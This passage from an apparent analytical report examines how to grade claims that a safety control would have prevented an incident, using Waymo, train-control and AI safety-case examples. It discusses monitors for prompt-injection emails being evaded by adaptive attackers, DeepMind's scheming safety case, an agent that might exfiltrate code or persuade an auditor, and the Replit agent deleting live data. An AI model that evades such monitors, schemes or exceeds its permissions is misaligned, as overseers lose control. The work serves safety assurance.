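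These findings make it unreasonable to assume that every attacker will switch to the next-best path. But they may understate the problem for software. A burglar has to find another house and risk arrest, while someone attacking an AI assistant can often test many versions of a message privately and with little effort. New methods also spread. Sandler observes that news reports let terrorists copy one another's innovations, and a published attack on software is at least as easy to copy.

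A reviewer can report both results, such as 92 per cent for attackers who never change course and 17 per cent for attackers who all switch to path B. Evidence about who is likely to attack can narrow the range. Verizon advises that basic controls lead criminals to choose easier targets, which suggests that many do not persist against one victim. The lower figure is the better guide for a spy agency that wants one organisation's emails.

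### When a static test is enough

A static test is enough to reject a control. If a filter with its normal settings misses the recorded email, no adaptive test is needed to conclude that the filter would not have blocked that email.

Passing a static test can also be enough if the attacker had no chance to adapt. For example, if a criminal has already sent the same malicious package to 40 companies and cannot change it, reviewers can replay the attack to see which companies the control would have protected from that package. Accidents such as the Replit deletion don't require a test with an adaptive attacker either, although reviewers should still vary the circumstances.

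Some controls block a harmful action whatever the attacker writes. If an assistant has no permission to send anything outside the company, rewording an email will not give it that permission. As with separate databases, the evidence comes mainly from the design, and a static test can confirm that the control is installed correctly. An adaptive test is still useful for finding routes the designers overlooked.

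For EchoLeak, a static test of a filter supports only a very narrow claim, since Aim's researchers were unlikely to give up after one blocked email. A vendor whose filter stops the recorded email can say:

> This filter blocks the email that Aim used to demonstrate EchoLeak. We have not tested whether someone who knew about the filter could have written another email that got through.

The vendor would need the early 2025 version of Copilot to support its claim that the filter would have prevented the theft of data through Copilot at that time. It would have to give skilled testers a copy of the filter and at least the three months that Aim's researchers spent, then compare their results with and without the filter. Microsoft is probably the only company that could restore that version, so nobody else could test the claim. Outsiders can still test the filter on a current assistant, which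 would be more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the filter.

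## How past predictions compared with results after installation

The surest way to check a prevention claim is to install the control and count the incidents that follow, but people seldom compare that count with the claim. Two transport controls allow a partial comparison. Waymo simulated its driverless cars in old fatal crashes, and the cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. American railways had to install automatic braking after decades of findings that it could have prevented accidents. Neither control faces an attacker, so their effects are easier to predict than those of a filter against prompt injection.

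### Waymo's simulated crashes

*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) examined whether Waymo's software would have avoided fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a driverless taxi service. The study drew its cases from all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 follow-up, explains why the researchers excluded 35 of 107 crashes, leaving 72. They received no records for 15, and the road had changed too much at the site of another. The other 19 involved no car or light truck that the software could replace, happened where the map no longer matched the road, or happened on roads that Waymo's service did not use, such as those with speed limits above 45 miles an hour. The result for a third of the crashes is therefore unknown,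 and faster crashes may be harder to avoid.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and witness statements. Its engineers did not know that Waymo would use their work, so they had no reason to make the crashes look avoidable. Waymo then ran 91 simulations, replacing one driver with its software in each.

| Driver the software replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
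|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who began the conflict | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row follows almost directly from the test's design. Waymo let its software drive as it normally would, and the software does not speed or run red lights, so it never made the original driver's mistake. But a driverless car might start conflicts in ways that people don't, and a collection of crashes between human drivers wouldn't include those.

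The second row is a harder test because the other driver still does something dangerous. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the software could do little about it.

### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

The software would have avoided 82 per cent of these crashes, but any sober, alert driver might have done as well. According to the police, many of the original drivers were impaired. The 2022 study therefore compared the software with a modelled driver who is sober and always watching the danger. This driver reacts after a typical delay, then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in real near-crashes.

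The researchers set aside the three rear-end cases, which left 36. In 20 of these, Waymo's software avoided the crash without emergency action, for example by slowing early. In the other 16 it had to brake or swerve urgently. The software avoided 12 of those 16 collisions, and the model of an attentive human avoided 10.

The comparison doesn't quite show that attention alone would have prevented most of the crashes, because the modelled human takes over from Waymo's software only once the conflict begins. The modelled human therefore starts at the speed the software chose and benefits from any early slowing. An attentive driver who had approached faster might have avoided fewer than 10 crashes. Scanlon and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, in which the model takes over from the original driver instead.

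The software's emergency reactions prevented only two more collisions than an attentive person's would have, too few to establish a general difference. The difference was larger for serious injuries. The software removed 93 per cent of the risk in the 16 conflicts and the model of an attentive person removed 84 per cent, so less than half as much risk remained with the software. Most of the improvement over the original drivers came from careful driving and constant attention. Other controls, such as a speed limiter or a device that stops drunk people from driving, might provide some of that improvement more cheaply.

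### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That means about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

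This figure counts crashes involving Waymo's cars regardless of which driver started the conflict, so the closest match in the 2021 study is the combined result for both roles, 84 of 91 simulations (92 per cent). The two numbers are encouragingly close, but partly by luck, because they measure different things.

The simulations covered fatal crashes, while the road figure combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to test deaths separately. The road figure also includes any crash the software caused. The simulations could not include such crashes, so the road figure is the stricter test. Both the 2021 study and the road figure leave out freeways, but the study used one version of the software in one city, and the road figure pools every version used in five metropolitan areas since driverless service began.

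The human drivers used for comparison also differ. In the simulations, the software replaced drivers who had all been in fatal crashes. On the road, Waymo compares it with everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. The company adjusts for which parts of a city its cars use but not for the time of day. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which reduces the number of people who could be injured. Empty trips probably don't explain much of the benefit, because crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82 per cent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

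The simulations were a good guide to the results for rear-end crashes but a poor one for crashes at intersections. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, as the three unchanged simulations suggested. The other four collisions in the simulations all happened at intersections, yet real injury crashes there fell by 96 per cent.

Waymo has an interest in all these results, but its crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires. The company also publishes the data behind its calculations, so outsiders can repeat them.

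### Estimates for automatic train braking

*Positive train control* automatically slows or stops a train if the driver is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch set the wrong way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, spent decades campaigning for it. Its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) counts more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, in which almost 300 people died.

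The list includes only accidents that the NTSB investigated, so it leaves out most minor ones. It also uses one name for technology that changed over 50 years. The first accident on the list was a collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the NTSB responded by asking the railway regulator to study whether it could require "a form of automatic train control" where passenger trains meet other trains.

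Each judgment that a control would have prevented an accident also depends on a condition that the total of preventable accidents leaves out. In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its driver was texting, and 25 people died in the collision that followed. NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) states that positive train control would have prevented the accident "had it been monitoring the trains that collided".

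The Railroad Safety Advisory Committee's *Implementation of Positive Train Control Systems* (1999), written for the Federal Railroad Administration, describes a more systematic review. Analysts selected about 6,400 of the more than 25,000 accidents reported between 1988 and 1997 because they had causes that positive train control might address. A team from railway management, labour and the regulator then judged each accident against four versions of the system, marking it as preventable, possibly preventable, or likely to have done less damage.

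The team judged that the most basic version would have prevented 393 accidents and might have prevented another 82. For the most capable version, the figures were 685 and 259. Someone promoting the system could therefore cite 944 accidents and a sceptic 393 from the same review. The committee summarised the result as 40 to 60 preventable accidents a year. The team knew how every accident had ended. It settled each verdict by consensus, so the counts don't show whether members initially disagreed. Doctors often disagree when they judge whether deaths were preventable.

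The NTSB's list averages about 3 accidents a year, far fewer than the committee's estimate of 40 to 60. But the number of deaths is nearly the same, at about 6 a year on the list and 7 in the estimate, probably because the NTSB investigates the worst accidents, and those cause most of the deaths. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to how many lives the system might save but a poor guide to how many accidents it would prevent.

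Neither count shows whether the system was worth its cost. The committee estimated that equipping the largest freight railways with the basic version would cost $1.2 billion over 20 years and produce about $500 million in safety benefits. The most capable version would cost $7.8 billion and produce about $850 million in benefits. The Federal Railroad Administration repeatedly said that direct safety benefits could not justify making the system compulsory. In 2009 it estimated those benefits at $90 million a year, compared with more than $10 billion for installation and $850 million a year for maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

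Congress was already considering requiring the system when the Chatsworth collision happened, and the bill became law 34 days later. The NTSB and the regulator did not really contradict each other. The system could have prevented some terrible accidents, but about 95 per cent of the 7,695 people who died in rail-related accidents in the decade to February 2016 were trespassers or people at level crossings, whom it was not designed to protect. Whether to spend billions on preventing rare disasters is partly a question of values that counting preventable accidents can't settle.

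### What happened after the railways installed it

US law required railways to install positive train control by 2015, but Congress later moved the deadline to 2018, with extensions to the end of 2020. Fatal train crashes happened in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018, where railways were still installing the system. A claim that it "would have prevented" an accident leaves out the years an industry needs to get it working.

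Accidents abroad had already shown that an installed system may not be running. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2013 derailment in Spain that killed 79 passengers. Investigators later found that staff had switched off the train control system on some locomotives because it was not working properly. Before a 2016 collision in Germany, someone had apparently switched off a similar system so that a late train could make up time.

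Evidence on American accidents since 2020 covers the types of accidents more than how many there were. FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next level* reports that the NTSB called positive train control "a safety win" but identified three gaps. The system could not reliably locate the back of the train ahead, so trains moving at restricted speed could still collide. It did not stop trains from running off the end of the track in terminals, where railways can get exemptions. Dispatchers and track workers could also still misunderstand each other about which stretch of track was closed.

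The system is meant to prevent both collisions between trains and intrusions into work zones, so the broadest promises made for it were overstated. But FreightWaves gives no accident counts, and a list of gaps doesn't show whether the railways now avoid anything like 40 to 60 accidents a year. A similar team could test this directly by applying the 1999 rules to every accident reported since 2021 and adjusting for changes in traffic. A drop of 40 to 60 accidents a year should be visible within a year or two. The effect on deaths would take much longer to judge, because Chatsworth alone killed more than three times as many people as the system was supposed to save in an average year.

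The estimates also left out new problems for staff. For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study*, Hooey, Marfise and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 railway workers who had confidentially reported an incident involving the system. Thirty said it had distracted them in the previous three months. Twenty-six said it had increased their workload, and nobody reported a decrease. Some described the system dropping out during a journey or missing a temporary speed limit.

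These percentages don't apply to railway staff in general. Everyone interviewed had already reported a problem, 55 other people with relevant reports declined or didn't return the call, and none of the largest freight railways took part. The interviews also ended in March 2021, soon after the deadline, although most of the workers had used the system for at least a year. The interviews are good evidence that such problems occur, but not of how often they occur.

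Earlier research for the Federal Railroad Administration had raised different worries, including that drivers would rely on the system too much and lose their skills. In the interviews, 37 of the 40 workers said they did not tend to rely on it to handle the train. People may not notice their own reliance, but being distracted by false or confusing alerts seems to have been the more immediate problem.

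### Which of these conditions AI incidents share

Both sets of predictions were most reliable where they depended on mechanics, because engineers can calculate whether a train will stop before a red signal or a car before an intersection. The railway predictions were weakest on whether the system would be installed, switched on and given correct speed limits. Waymo avoided most of that uncertainty because it builds and runs the cars itself.

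| Condition | Waymo | Train control | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete incident pool | Every fatal crash in one city, but a third dropped out | Yes in the 1999 review, no in the NTSB's list | Seldom in public, possible with a company's own logs |
| Known mechanics | Yes for vehicles, modelled for people | Yes for braking, no for staff | Only for controls such as enforced permissions |
| No attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes for accidents, no for attacks |
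| Fair comparison | An attentive driver | Costs and simpler versions | Possible, with cheaper safeguards |
| Later measurement | Crashes per mile, with public data | Known gaps and staff reports | Possible if developers count sessions as well as failures |

The Replit deletion shares more of these conditions than EchoLeak does. No attacker was involved, and a database that rejects an agent's commands is about as predictable as a brake. If a control depends on what a language model decides to do, predictions have to rely on replaying the agent instead of on physics, and the results may not hold for the next model.

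Even railways may have attackers. The Railroad Safety Advisory Committee considered an addition that would stop a train if a vehicle was stuck on a level crossing, but warned that people might park on crossings deliberately to stop trains and steal their cargo. Attackers could similarly disrupt AI agents by sending suspicious messages if a control halts work whenever it detects one.

A fair comparison is the easiest condition for an AI developer to copy. In the earlier invented example, the approval tool would have stopped 5 of 14 data losses. Suppose that tested backups would have restored the data in 4 of those 5 cases. For a customer who already had such backups, the tool would have prevented permanent loss in only one case and saved recovery time in the other four. Waymo made the same kind of comparison when it measured its software against an attentive driver instead of the drivers who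 crashed.

Later measurement is harder because serious failures may be rare. If an agent deletes live data in one session in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions without a deletion to be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen at all:

e^(−300,000/100,000) = e⁻³ ≈ 5%

This is the chance of seeing no deletions in that many sessions if the control does nothing. Showing that the rate has fallen by at least 90 per cent would take about 3 million sessions without a deletion. A developer with 10,000 sessions a month would need two and a half years to get even the first result, and would probably have changed the model several times by then.

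Waymo has the same difficulty with deaths, and for now reports injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common. An AI developer could similarly record every time an agent tries to delete live data, including attempts that other safeguards stopped, and report the share that the new control blocked.

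## Writing and reviewing the claim in an AI safety case

A developer usually has to decide whether to release an AI system before anyone can count the incidents a new control prevents. The safety case therefore relies on predictions, some of which may be based on the claim that a control would have prevented past incidents.

### How a safety case fits together

Six British industries already used safety cases when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, and argues that each is unlikely enough. The argument can take four forms:

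- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could not cause the harm under the restrictions in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe.

A prevention claim fits most naturally into a control argument. But Clymer and colleagues expect such an argument to assume that some users or AI systems will try their best available strategy. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, looks for those strategies and has to show that they fail. Replaying an old incident tests only a strategy that someone used when the control was absent.

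Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a company wants to give its staff an AI assistant that reads their email and files. It plans to buy a monitor that looks for hidden instructions in emails. If the monitor suspects an attack, it pauses the assistant before anything leaves the company and asks a member of staff to approve or refuse. The vendor advertises that the monitor "stopped 5 of 5" past incidents, and the company writes:

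- **Claim:** Outsiders will rarely be able to make the assistant leak confidential files by sending an email.
- **Argument:** The monitor will stop most of these attacks, because it would have prevented five earlier ones.
- **Evidence:** In replays, the monitor flagged all five emails.

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim or an inference in the case. One defeater here is that the vendor read the five emails before designing the monitor. The company could answer it with tests on other emails, or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer matters. If it can do neither, it has to assess the remaining risk, and someone with the authority to accept that risk has to do so openly. Assurance 2.0 aims for a case in which no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

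The method also requires the *theory* behind each argument, which explains why that way of showing safety works and when it applies. The company's argument depends on an unstated theory that a control which stops past attacks will also stop future ones. This is reasonable for a database that rejects every command from an agent, but much less reasonable for a monitor that attackers can study.

### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case

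Unstated theories can weaken even a carefully written safety case. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

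DeepMind argued that an AI with bad intentions would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other. The claim that an AI would need both abilities was a theory, though DeepMind did not present it as one. The theory depended partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

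The reviewers looked for counter-examples among past incidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In each case, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide it.

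Past incidents are good evidence here because the premise is that something cannot happen, so a single case refutes it without any counterfactual. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, but the Knight Capital loss was too small to count as severe harm, which the reviewers define as at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also restrict the premise to deliberate harm. Accidents are weaker evidence about that, because an engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to conceal, whereas an AI that plants a fault has to hide its purpose at least until the change goes live. Even so, concealing one bad change probably takes much less skill than DeepMind's theory required.

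Barrett and colleagues also judged DeepMind's test results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly on the kinds of task DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. Similarly, results from replaying five emails are weaker evidence about ordinary work than about those five emails.

DeepMind had also not defined severe harm or described in practical terms how people would oversee the model. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

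The review is deliberately one-sided. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for support for its own case. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but there was no further exchange. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. Clymer and colleagues recommend making such opposition routine by having independent experts write a "risk case", which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case.

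### Four grades of wording

A developer can avoid many of these problems by wording a prevention claim no more strongly than the evidence allows. The four grades in the table are a new proposal, but most of their requirements come from existing practice. The defeaters come from Assurance 2.0, the tests by informed attackers from computer security, and the use of frozen controls partly from finance. The rules on fair comparison and open reporting follow the RAVE checklist, which has 15 recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers. Experts from universities, insurers and industry published it in 2024.

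| Grade | Wording it allows | What the developer must show | Defeaters to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | "The control addresses a cause of this incident" | A reliable record of the cause, and an explanation of how the control acts on it | The cause is a guess; the control deals with a different problem |
| Path | "The control interrupts the recorded path" | A named version that blocks a recorded step in a replay, or a design that rules the step out | The replay omits something important; the step often fails without the control; customers get a different version |
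| Incident | "The control would probably have prevented this incident" | A probability above 50 per cent that the harm would not have happened, allowing for whether the control would have been running and people would have acted on it | The agent or attacker finds another way; the harm happens later; the control causes a different harm |
| Rate | "The control lowers the rate of incidents of this kind" | Less harm with the control than in a fair comparison without it, on held-out incidents or in actual use, plus a test by informed attackers if attackers cause the harm | The designers knew the test cases; the two groups differ in other ways; the harm moves elsewhere |

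The incident grade normally requires evidence for the cause and path grades as well. A control can earn the rate grade without earning the incident grade, and vice versa. The control in the earlier example that closes one of 20 routes to a harm would earn the incident grade for an incident on that route, but it barely lowers the overall rate. Another control might halve the rate of a class of incidents but be useless against the incident that prompted its purchase.

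A low grade reflects the evidence a developer has produced so far, so an excellent control may start with the cause grade because nobody has tested it.

### From "5 of 5" to 32 per cent

The monitor's "5 of 5" earns the path grade if the replays are sound. For anything stronger, the vendor freezes the design and hires outside testers, who collect 40 attack emails that played no part in it. Without the monitor, 36 of the 40 attacks succeed (90 per cent). With it, 4 succeed (10 per cent):

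reduction on held-out attacks = 1 − 10%/90% ≈ 89%

The testers then get a copy of the monitor and six weeks to find ways round it. This time 20 of the 40 attacks succeed with the monitor on, while their best attacks without it still succeed 90 per cent of the time:

reduction against an adaptive attacker = 1 − 50%/90% ≈ 44%

Both tests flatter the monitor in two ways. The testers kept it switched on throughout, and they counted an attack as stopped whenever the monitor paused the assistant. In practice, the company's logs show the monitor running 90 per cent of the time. In an exercise with realistic requests, staff refused 80 per cent of the harmful ones and approved the rest. The estimate becomes:

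44% × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 32%

The monitor would therefore stop about 32 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, reducing the attackers' success rate from 90 to about 61 per cent. At that rate, the company can no longer claim that outsiders will "rarely" succeed, so it needs another safeguard, such as removing the assistant's permission to send files outside the company.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that they are independent. They would not be if attackers could tell when the monitor was off, or if the requests that staff wrongly approved came mostly from attacks that the monitor had caught. The company took the figures from three separate sources, so it has no evidence either way. Without the assumption, the reduction could be anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent. The monitor misses 56 per cent of the attacks, is off for 10 per cent and has its warning overruled in 20 per cent.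 If these failures never overlap, they add up to 86 per cent, and the other 14 per cent of attacks are stopped. If the other two problems affect only attacks that the monitor would have missed anyway, 44 per cent are stopped.

The small sample adds uncertainty. With 20 successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate against the monitor could plausibly be from about 34 to 66 per cent. Even assuming independence, the final reduction would then be between about 19 and 45 per cent. The vendor could reasonably publish a range of 14 to 45 per cent, as long as it explains that the range allows for either dependence or sampling error but not both. If both were as bad as they could plausibly be, the monitor might provide no protection.

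The incident grade requires a different calculation, because the monitor definitely flags the email used in each of the five incidents. If the attacker would have given up after one failure, the probability of prevention is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. If the attacker would have studied the monitor and tried again, 32 per cent is the better estimate. The weighted average is above 50 per cent only if the attacker had more than a 45 per cent chance of giving up. The vendor might be able to argue this for a criminal who sent the same email to thousands of companies, but not for a team that had spent months on one target.

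A statement that matches the evidence might read:

> The monitor flagged the emails from five past incidents, but we had used those emails to design it. Outside testers then tried 40 attacks we had not seen against version 3, and the monitor cut their success rate from 90 to 10 per cent. After six weeks with a copy of the monitor, the testers raised the success rate to 50 per cent. We estimate that the monitor defeats about 32 per cent of attacks by people who know about it (plausible range 14 to 45 per cent), allowing for the time it is switched off and for staff who approve harmful requests.

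### Grading a claim from Google

Published claims seldom include this much information. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends that AI companies try STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a pencil-and-paper method for finding design flaws before they cause harm. Analysts map which people and programs control each part of a system and what information they receive, then ask how each action could become unsafe, for example if it is taken too late or not at all. To show that STPA need not be expensive, Mylius cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done the analysis beforehand.

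Mylius attributes the words to *STPA at Google*, a 2021 work by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT, but quotes them a second time as "at least 4 other major incidents". The word "other" could matter. If the engineers began with one incident and found defects that explained four others, those four would be somewhat better evidence than incidents they had set out to explain. But Mylius does not name the incidents or report whether the engineers knew about them during the analysis. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), a later article on the subject for the computing association USENIX, does not repeat the figure.

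The claim is also about a method of analysis. For the method to have prevented an incident, someone would have had to apply it to the right system, find the defect without knowing what it would cause, and persuade colleagues to fix it in time, and the fix would have had to work. Google's other accounts contain some evidence on each of these steps.

Even at a company that promotes the analysis, people might not have done it. In the undated article *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop attended. People who took the workshop enjoyed it, but most did not then try the method on their own systems.

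The evidence that analysts can find important flaws in advance is much better. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, told a workshop that STPA had several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. Hindsight cannot have produced those findings, but the outages still happened, so finding a flaw is not enough to prevent the harm. Falzone and Sloss also mention "hundreds of scenarios" that Google's analyses have uncovered. To judge whether engineers could have picked out the urgent flaws, we would need to know how many of the unfixed flaws never caused an outage.

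An outage in 2021 illustrates the remaining steps. One of Google's programs automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for services that do not use them. It received a figure that was too low for a critical service and scheduled a drastic cut. The system waited several weeks so that someone could object, but according to Falzone and Sloss it sent no notification. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage.

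A notification addresses a documented cause of this outage, so it gets the cause grade. It would get the path grade only if Google showed that the notification reached someone who could stop the cut. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage, with a delay of 30 days, and writes that many similar ones "could have been easily avoided" if people had known about the danger. But in that account, there were signs of the coming cut, and no engineer was monitoring them. Anyone defending the claim therefore has to explain why engineers would have read a new notification and recognised this cut as a mistake.

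Google's boldest claim concerns an incident that never happened, in which Google Maps might have sent drivers down a closed street. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a planned program for showing closed roads on the map. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and send only the differences to the map. If an update failed, the next comparison would find no difference, so the program would never try again. According to Thomas and colleagues, an analysis that took 26 hours of engineers' time found seven critical flaws in the program after its design had won approval.

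The flaw follows from the program's logic, and correcting it would clearly interrupt the path that Klein and colleagues describe. On one slide, they go further and write, "This incident never happened, because we used STPA". That is true only if the flaw would otherwise have survived testing, caused a failure after launch and gone unnoticed long enough to do harm. Thomas and colleagues estimate that without the analysis the flaws would have taken up weeks or months "in testing or post-launch", so ordinary testing might have caught them. Elsewhere in the 2025 slides, Klein and colleagues claim more carefully that STPA "found additional issues" for incidents that had already happened.

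As Mylius quotes it, the claim about four major incidents earns at most the cause grade. Even that requires trusting that the defects really match the incidents, since a reader can't check unnamed ones. The words "would likely have prevented" belong to the incident grade. Google may hold evidence that would justify them, such as incident reports and a dated list of the defects. If it does not, a fair version would be:

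> Two engineers analysed the system and found defects that match the causes of at least four major incidents. We have not tested whether engineers who did not know about those incidents would have found the same defects, or whether we would have fixed them in time.

Google could run that test by giving design documents from before each incident to trained analysts who had never heard of the incident, along with documents for similar systems that caused no trouble. The analysts would list the flaws they wanted fixed first, and Google would count how often the real cause was among them. At something like 26 hours per system, ten systems would take one engineer only about seven working weeks.

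STPA is still well suited to finding defeaters, which doesn't require any claim about the past. Mylius applied it to a proposed safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out secret code. The analysis showed that security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down if research managers objected, and that the agent might talk a human auditor into approving malicious work. Either possibility could defeat a claim that an alarm would have stopped the leak.

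### A checklist for reviewers

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's assessment, first individually and then as a group. For a prevention claim, each reviewer can write down how the control might have failed before seeing the developer's success rate. The reviewers then ask:

1. What decision will the claim support, and which of the four grades does its wording need?
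2. Which incident, which version of the control and what harm does the claim cover, and from what moment does it assume the control was present?
3. How reliable is the record of each step that the control would have blocked?
4. What rule selected the incidents, who wrote it and when, and how many incidents that meet the rule have an unknown result?
5. Which of the incidents did the designers know about, and how many designs did they try?
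6. How often did the harm fail to recur when nothing had changed?
7. Who tried to get round the control, what did they know about it, and how long did they spend?
8. How much of the time does the control run, and which systems does it leave out?
9. What share of true warnings do people act on, and how many false ones do they receive?
10. What would a cheaper safeguard have achieved on the same incidents?
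11. What theory connects the past incidents to the system in the safety case, and did anyone look for counter-examples?
12. Does the final estimate multiply figures that may not be independent, and does it come with a range?
13. Which defeaters remain unanswered, and who has accepted the risk?
14. What event would make the developer withdraw or retest the claim?

The last question matters because a safety case can become outdated while the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a case still holds and revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case. A new version of the assistant or a published method of evading the email monitor should trigger another test of the monitor.

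### Whether the standards ask too much

A developer could object that these standards discard useful evidence. Serious incidents are rare, and a team that loses a customer's data learns something important from that single case. Requiring held-out incidents and weeks of adaptive testing might delay a fix that any competent engineer would recommend. Estimates can also give a false impression of precision. In The Prodcast's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, who works on the reliability of Google Maps, says it is very hard to give an accurate probability without many samples. His team therefore ranks possible failures partly by how many ways each could happen, and gives more weight to the cost of preventing them.

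The amount of work a review takes is also a fair complaint. The DeepMind review took four person-months for one round of comments on one safety case, and a small company could not do that much work for every control it installs. The review also acknowledges that developers are under intense commercial pressure to release products.

But the grades restrict only what a developer may claim. A team can install a control at once if it has earned the cause or path grade, especially if the control is cheap and unlikely to do harm. The Prodcast's guests choose fixes in much this way, without needing a probability. The stronger grades are necessary when someone wants to rely on the control, for example by releasing a more dangerous system or removing another safeguard. Mylius similarly argues that the effort spent on preventing a threat should match the severity of its possible effects.

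Reviewers can also save time by first asking the questions that are quickest to answer. Barrett and colleagues note that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected DeepMind's case and asked for missing information, such as a full analysis of how the system could cause harm, before spending more time on the review. A reviewer who learns that the vendor designed its monitor around the five incidents can reject "would have prevented" within minutes and offer the path wording instead.

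Buyers may prefer a vendor that promises prevention to one that says its product "interrupts the recorded path", so a careful vendor could lose sales unless buyers and regulators apply the same grades to every vendor's claims. Replit would have had little to lose by making the narrower claim in July 2025. It could have announced that separate databases would block the agent's recorded route to the live data, and separated them just as quickly. The design alone could establish that claim, without any held-out incidents.
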